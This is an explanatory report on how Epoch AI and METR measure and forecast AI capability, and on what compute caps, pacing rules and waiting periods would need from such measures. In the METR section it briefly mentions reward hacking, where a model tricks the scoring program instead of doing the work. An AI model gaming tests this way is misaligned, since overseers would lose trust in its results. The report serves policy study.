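# Organizations that measure and forecast AI capability, and what enforceable caps would need from them

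## What a cap on AI capability needs from measurement

A capability cap is a binding limit on how capable an AI system may be, or on how fast AI capability may grow, with consequences for whoever crosses it. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and the head of one leading AI company have published proposals for such limits. The proposals differ widely in severity, but nearly all depend on measuring how capable a model is. Ideally, someone could also forecast a model's capability before its developer builds it.

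A small number of organizations measure and forecast AI capability today. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single scale. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Academic groups and forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, try to predict how capability will change. Governments also have their own bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office.

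### How developers train and test a model

Today's AI models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers ("weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes training as a long series of small changes to those numbers that improve the network's score on some task. In the first stage, pretraining, the task is to predict the next word, repeated across a very large amount of text. A later stage usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

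Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 30 quadrillion years to do 10^24 of them.

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As models improve, they can all reach full marks on a benchmark, so it no longer shows which model is best. Researchers call this saturation.

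Scores also depend on the tester. An AI model does better with better prompts, software tools, extra computation and further training, and the effort a tester puts into these is called elicitation. Two testers can therefore correctly report quite different scores for the same model.

### Ceilings, stages and speed limits

The simplest proposals set a fixed ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty against AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. This ceiling is low enough to prohibit training some existing models again. By the paper's figures,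 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

Aguirre would allow a thousand times more. The *Appendixes* (2025) to Aguirre's essay contain an example with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training and a second ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second for running the finished model. The first limit would keep AI from becoming too powerful, the second from operating too quickly. (A cluster working at exactly the second limit would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations.)

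ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, comes closer to limiting capability itself. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. The first should prevent superintelligence for 20 years, the second should build a stable international system, and only the third would found a science of intelligence, including a way to measure it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's director, argues that compute limits should be combined with tests of whether an AI matches humans in general competence. An AI that does AI research as well as a person could quickly lead to much stronger systems. Miotti also concedes that nobody has a way to measure intelligence yet, so the plan needs the measurement at the start but schedules the science behind it for the end. Miotti answers that people developed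 temperature scales by experiment, and that AI testers can begin just as crudely, by giving AI systems remote workers' jobs and recording where they fail.

Other proposals work in stages. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. After that the government would choose between two regimes:

- Companies must spend at least (for example) 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The government adjusts these percentages as it measures what the models can do.
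- Companies may automate AI research only with models below a certain capability level, which could rise over time. As a workable version, Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The last stage would cap risk itself, with outside assessors checking that a company causes less than, say, a 1% existential risk per month. A regulator needs some measure of capability or risk to justify adjusting any of these limits. For capability, Lifland and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale, with some private benchmarks added.

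A limit on pace slows improvement without setting a final ceiling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but in September he called for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Developers could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and has delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

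*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. It explains that researchers lose little because they keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both papers' estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes 14 days as so inadequate that it is almost beyond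 comment.

The wait needs a trigger, whatever its length. Amodei's legislation would apply to "significantly greater" capabilities, and Anthropic's experiment to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", but neither phrase comes with a numerical threshold. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), defines a lag in two ways. Companies may use only models that are some months old, or only models no more capable than those they had some months ago. An inspector can check the first rule from a model's age, but would need a scale of capability to check the second.

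Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid that scale by limiting an input, the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities work. Each company would log everything its chips do, classify each job as capabilities work or not, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks) and let an outside auditor verify them. The cap would then push compute toward serving customers and safety research. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They admit that "capabilities" work is hard to define crisply. Because the cap limits only a share, a company that doubles its stock of chips can also double its research compute without breaking the rule. A regulator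 would still have to measure the models to know whether the cap is slowing progress.

All of this is recent and unsettled. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first.

### Why most proposals count compute

These writers worry about what a model can do, not about compute itself, but most of them still write the limit in terms of compute.

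A developer can work out the compute of a training run in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, but has no comparable way to work out the capability of the resulting model. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating compute to a model's performance, show that a bigger run will give a better model. But Miotti points out that people who know these laws still cannot say at what point an AI will code as well as a given professional or start to persuade people.

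Compute also leaves physical traces. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, as Scher and colleagues note, and a handful of companies make them. Inspectors can find the chips, count them and monitor how they are used. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* treats total training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do, and legislators have relied on that link enough to write compute thresholds into law.

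The link is loose, though. Fuel consumption gives a fair idea of how far a car has gone, until someone fits a better engine. Better algorithms and better data do the same for AI, and Scher and colleagues expect models at their own ceiling to become more capable every year, "potentially much more". They would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. A developer can also spend more computation when the model answers questions, which a limit on training compute misses entirely. (Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, could serve as the limit in place of compute.)

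Even counting compute takes some care. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small one with another 10^24 FLOP. A naive count includes only the small model's own training, which puts it exactly at the draft treaty's ceiling. Aguirre's accounting rules also include the large model's compute, which puts the small model at about 100 times the ceiling.

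Aguirre proposes that an international agency lower the ceiling to compensate for better algorithms. To decide how far to lower it, the agency would have to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. The first ceiling is hard to choose for the same reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists suggestions from 10^21 FLOP, by Miotti and Wasil (2023) in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, up to 10^25. Including Aguirre's example, the range spans a factor of a million. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low number for that reason.

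### Six requirements for an enforceable measure

A government that wants to enforce a cap needs a measure of capability, either to define the limit itself or to set and adjust a limit on compute. The measure must predict a model's capability before training, allow comparison between models from different developers, have a known margin of error, resist gaming, track how dangerous models are, and withstand a legal challenge.

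The first need is to predict a model's capability before training, because the strictest proposals forbid the training run itself. Testing the finished model is too late, since its developer can already use it internally and a thief can copy it. Waiting periods require less, because a regulator could test the new model after training and then decide whether the waiting period begins.

A cap also binds competitors, and each will want to know that the others face the same rule. That requires measuring models with different designs, tools and chips on one scale, and eliciting their capabilities to the same standard. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* gives comparability across models, tasks and research groups as a reason to build a formal theory of AI measurement. Miotti also wants the scale anchored to human performance, because a policymaker can't tell from one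 chatbot's two-point lead over another what either can do in a job.

A regulator can't set a limit sensibly without knowing how large the measurement error could be. Miotti describes the engineer's method of finding the dangerous level, applying a safety factor and stopping short of it. If danger begins at 100 points on some scale and the measure is never off by more than 5, a regulator can permit models up to 95. If the size of the error is unknown, any margin is a guess. A regulator that relies on a forecast must also allow for the forecast's error. The position is better for compute, where Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could hold the error in compute disclosures to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat.

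Companies would have reason to cheat under a cap. Developers now gain from high scores, and the familiar abuse is training on the test questions, which is why Lifland and colleagues want private benchmarks. A developer near a capability limit would instead gain from a low score, and could get one by testing its model with poor prompts and no tools. Private questions wouldn't prevent this, so the regulator would need testers who can elicit a model's best performance themselves. Caps on inputs invite other kinds of cheating, such as labeling capabilities work as safety work or moving it to someone else's chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs verified compute figures, because a company can always do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors.

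A general capability score may also fail to track risk. It could rise because models got better at school mathematics, or stay flat while they learned to do something harmful that no benchmark covers. Aguirre instead bases tiers of regulation on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and Miotti sets the danger line at the point where AI can do AI research as well as people. Lifland and colleagues call every option except a direct limit on risk an imperfect proxy.

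Finally, a company that loses the right to train or release a model may go to court, where the regulator will have to defend the measurement. Amodei would give the government power to block models, but through "a well-defined administrative process" that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that the government can avoid contested judgment calls, given the state of risk assessment. The need for measurements that hold up in court conflicts with two of the other requirements. Private test questions are harder to game, but a company's lawyers will ask to see them. Expert risk assessments come closest to measuring the actual danger, but they are also the most subjective evidence a regulator could bring.

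## Epoch AI and the single scale of general capability

Epoch AI collects data about AI and publishes much of it for free. Its databases cover AI models and their training compute, data centers, chip sales, AI companies, and polls about AI use. Its staff also write reports, short notes on single trends, a newsletter, and benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduces some of this work, including estimates of how many AI agents may soon exist, trade data on chips smuggled to China, and a new initiative to audit benchmarks.

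The most relevant product for capability caps is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It turns scores on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single number for each model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. But Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product and says it holds full rights to it.

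### How the index works

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a hard high-school mathematics competition. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 87% on the competition problems, and testing it on GSM8K would reveal almost nothing. Ho and colleagues address this by estimating model ability and test difficulty together.

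Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.1, models at 140, 150 and 160 score 27%, 50% and 73%. The curve then flattens, and models at 170 and 180 score 88% and 95%. If the slope were 0.3, the models at 140 and 160 would score 5% and 95%. A benchmark this steep separates models of similar capability well but saturates quickly.

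The same formula can link models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, with D = 120 and a = 0.1, and scored 50%. Its capability is 120. A middle model scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it at 140. It also scored 27% on a hard benchmark with the same slope, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 150. A new model took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%. Its capability is 160, 40 points above the old model's.

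None of these values is known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by looking for the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, so the estimates depend heavily on the links between tests. The paper and the public index both include only models with at least four benchmark results.

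The result fits the data fairly well. A model's single number accounts for about 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. That theory uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues had only average scores for many benchmarks. They point out that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both makes its questions count twice without adding information about the models. A company challenging its score in court could reasonably ask why Epoch grouped the questions into benchmarks as it did.

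### Anchors and error bars

The formula determines only relative positions, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One unit in the paper equals roughly 24 points on the index.

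Those 20 points between the two anchors correspond to a rise from 7% to 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, but only from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath.

Every other model's score can change, because Epoch refits the whole dataset as new results arrive. Epoch warns that values may shift slightly even for models with no new data, and the shifts can be larger over longer periods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at most 142.5 in Epoch's earlier dataset of 147 models, and 146.9 in the data Epoch used on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 to 147. Additional tests at better settings may explain some of these increases, but the models themselves had not changed. A law with a ceiling of 145 points would have allowed Sonnet 4.5 under the earlier scores and forbidden it under the later ones. To avoid this, a regulator could freeze one version of the index or set the limit relative to a named model.

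Epoch has calculated the margin of error in three ways. The original paper nudged one model's capability up or down until the formula fitted the data 5% worse. That shows how firmly the data hold a number in place, but doesn't translate into a probability. The index later used a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random sample from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates everything. Epoch's September analysis uses 500 such recalculations and reports 90% intervals. These are its figures for the four highest-scoring models at that date, with an older model for comparison:

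| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The intervals of the top four overlap almost completely. They are also about twice as wide as o3's, partly because o3 is close to an anchor. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is 150 by definition. New frontier models lie beyond the upper anchor, where a cap would apply and where the scale is less certain. Few models do well on the hardest benchmarks yet, which adds to the uncertainty, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

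Epoch has since replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). These comparisons are useful because the scores of two AI models given the same tests share some errors, so the difference between them can be fairly clear even when their intervals overlap.

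The new version also has a weakness, which Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score, taken literally, implies infinite capability. Analysts therefore clip such scores, replacing 100% with a slightly lower value, and their choice of value can affect the capability estimate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 69 points above. Results on other benchmarks will moderate the estimate, but a limit that depends on this choice would be hard to defend.

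### Current scores and the trend

Top scores have risen since September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are now roughly tied for the lead on the index.

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI compares this with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Both rates come from straight lines fitted to models that set a record on release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. At the faster rate, the 90% interval for Fable 5 in the table spans more than five months of progress.

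In the paper, Ho and colleagues used a computer search to find the date when the trend bends most sharply, and got a slightly different answer. The search put the change in April 2024, with progress about 1.95 times as fast afterward. That is five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning may not explain the whole change.

Enforcing a limit on the pace of AI progress would require detecting accelerations soon after they happen. Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and it usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where progress stayed steady. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On this evidence, a regulator could open an inquiry based on such a flag, but not impose a penalty.

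### How fast a compute limit loses its force

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how quickly better algorithms weaken a limit on training compute. They assume that capability depends on training compute, F, in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models, leaving out any trained on a larger model's answers, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year a developer needs about a sixth of the compute it needed the year before to reach the same capability.

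The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The three families give central estimates of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The outlier, 20, comes from Llama 3.1. Extra compute seems to have helped that family less, which leaves more of the industry's progress to be explained by algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to check. All three families predate reasoning models, so k may not describe how developers train today.

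This range is almost too wide to be useful to an agency that has to lower a compute ceiling every year. If the ceiling stayed at 10^24 FLOP for two years, then at the central estimate a developer could use that much compute to train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. The figure would still be 10^24 at the bottom of the range and 2.5 × 10^27 at the top. Ho and colleagues also estimate that if compute were frozen, capability would keep rising by about 0.3 of their units a year, which is roughly 7 points on the index, or half the recent pace.

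### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic tracks how fast its models improve with its own version of the index, the AECI. It applies Epoch's approach to a larger set of tests, including benchmarks that Anthropic keeps private. Because Anthropic owns these extra tests, it can write harder ones as soon as the old ones become too easy for its models.

An AECI score and an ECI score are still not comparable, even for the same model. The zero and the unit are conventions, so a score of 165 can't be interpreted without the anchors and the data behind it. Matching the anchors would only partly solve the problem. Suppose two indexes both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but one includes many more programming tests. A new model unusually good at programming will score higher on that index, and the difference will tend to grow as models move further beyond GPT-5. The two indexes may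 also use different prompts and tools for the same benchmark.

Outsiders could convert between the scales if they had both scores for many models, or if Anthropic released its private results so that Epoch could fit them together with its own. Without those private results, outsiders cannot recompute an AECI score or check its margin of error. The AECI is close to the mixed index that Lifland and colleagues suggest for a regulator, but the regulator would have to hold the private tests itself and run them on every company's models.

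### Whether a point has a fixed size

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and a steeper line on the chart should mean faster progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index, and that a score means nothing in isolation. Critics argue that the points have no meaningful size, because their spacing comes from the logistic formula rather than from observation.

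Stretching the scale so that the gaps between models' scores widen toward the top leaves every model's rank unchanged. If the S-shaped curves are bent to match, the stretched scale predicts every benchmark result exactly as well as the original. Progress that looks steady on the original scale looks explosive on the stretched one, and there is no way to tell from the benchmark results which is right. Epoch's scale is distinctive in that all the benchmarks share a single curve shape, but there is no obvious reason why tests of chess, chemistry and programming should all relate to general ability in the same way.

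Seismologists have a similar choice of scales. Each step in earthquake magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the same series of earthquakes can rise gradually when plotted by magnitude and steeply when plotted by energy. This is manageable for them because they can measure the energy, but nobody can measure an AI system's general capability except through more tests.

AI researchers already use two scales that differ in this way, the ECI and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains on the ECI appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

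The choice of tests may also distort the trend. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. After 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the newest models' strongest skills. If the index came to give those skills more weight, it would have shown an acceleration even if general ability had grown at the old pace. This could explain part of the jump from 6 to 14 points a year. The jump could also be entirely real, since reasoning may matter more at higher levels of ability.

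One defense of the index is that it predicts something outside itself. Ho and colleagues found that it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. That is good evidence of a common factor behind the scores. It doesn't establish how the scale's points should be spaced, because the researchers had to choose a logarithm to get a straight line.

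Another reply is that the exact curve makes little difference. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve does, and the long-term upward trend looks much the same under any reasonable choice. This is convincing for the trend, but less so for the gap between two neighboring models, which can depend on the curve chosen. Some defenders also accept that capability has many dimensions, but say the shape of any one line seldom matters because nearly every measure is rising quickly. That may be enough to judge whether AI is improving, but a regulator enforcing a numerical limit needs more.

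Researchers could test part of the dispute by refitting the index with several different curves, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks that predate it, and checking whether the acceleration remains. The critics would have a strong case if it disappeared, and the index would be more credible if it remained. Neither result would show that ten points means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

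How much this matters depends on the type of cap. A ban on models more capable than a named reference model requires only a reliable ranking, as does a rule limiting companies to using models no more capable than those they had some months ago. Amodei's waiting period is harder, because "significantly greater capabilities" refers to the size of a gap. A speed limit of, say, 7 points a year would need each point to represent the same gain in capability all the way up the scale, and the ECI can't guarantee that.

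### Specialists, tuned models and real work

A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Claude models tend to do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch therefore publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Which of the two ranks as more capable overall depends on how many tests of each kind the general index contains. Many of the tests in the cybersecurity index do not count toward the general score, so under a cap on that score, a model could become much better at attacking computer systems while its score hardly changed.

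Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models because developers tune them to particular tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than their scores suggest. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch runs many tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards.

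These precautions guard against companies that want high scores. A company trying to stay under a cap could instead exploit the four-benchmark minimum. If it let nobody run four benchmarks on a model, the model would have no score.

Epoch has recently compared the index with ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a project in which AI models attempt tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, in line with their similar scores on the index.

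A month later, the next versions of the two models were much further apart. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared six models, again grading by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two have about the same score on the index. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

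The tasks all come from one small organization, so a different employer might find a smaller gap or one in the other direction. Even so, a regulator relying on the index would have treated the two models as equals. Hong and colleagues suggest why benchmark scores can differ from performance at work. Benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, they often aim to distinguish new models from older ones rather than compare either with people, and developers sometimes train for the test. Epoch's office tasks avoid much of this problem, but they take more work to run than most standard benchmarks.

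## METR and the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work, usually at a 50% success rate. A legislator can picture a job that takes an engineer a day, but may have no idea what 150 points on the ECI means.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became an independent nonprofit in 2023. It says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its best-known work is the time horizon.

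### From timed engineers to a single number

METR's method starts with a set of 228 tasks, the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of long problems in machine learning research. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores each answer.

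METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

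METR next tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, to choose the software that gives it tools and to fix avoidable failures. It then runs the model about six times on every task in the main suite. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model tricks the scoring program instead of doing the work. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task:

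success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. Epoch uses the same S-shaped curve, but it infers a benchmark's difficulty from the AI models' scores. METR fixes a task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the time people need, so its results are in hours.

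Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. At 80%, a model succeeds four times for each failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter, or about 3.2 hours. The same model would succeed on 65% of 8-hour tasks and 35% of 32-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

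The gap between the two published figures can be even wider for a real model. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A law that forbade models with a horizon above one working day would ban Opus 4.6 if it used the 50% success rate, but allow it if it used the 80% rate. The right success rate depends on the danger. A hacker who can try a hundred times needs far less reliability than a company that wants to leave a model in charge of something.

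The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work on its own. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

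The people METR times are also new to each problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, so a 2-hour task may take much less time for someone who already knows the project.

### From minutes to days

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the results much better than a straight line. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. On the new suite, the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

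GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two and a half months later. This surprised even people at METR. Cotra, who works there, forecast in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The raw results are more persuasive. The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

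By this point the suite was nearly saturated. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the data gave little information about where a strong model's success rate would fall to 50%. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. The result was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which covers almost eleven months of progress at four months per doubling. METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

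METR also didn't measure every model. Over the summer, it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page as models without a time horizon, and it cautioned readers against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited staff and chooses which models to test, but a regulator couldn't skip a company's model for lack of time.

### How the analysis changes the answer

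In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. They had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. That lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A research note that METR published later that month examines other possible errors and tests a range of other reasonable choices.

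A model's measured 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. The standard curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails very short tasks, but real models sometimes do. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under a cap, a company could lower its model's official horizon by a quarter by making the model more reliable on trivial tasks.

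People also differ in speed. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With errors this large, METR probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The note's attempt to remove this effect lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the plausible reduction ranges from zero to 60%.

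An independent check published on November 29 moves the results the other way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR estimates a task's length by averaging only the times of people who completed it. Someone who gave up after six hours isn't counted, although the failure suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. Including failed attempts raises the horizons.

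| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on steep slopes (METR adopted this) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
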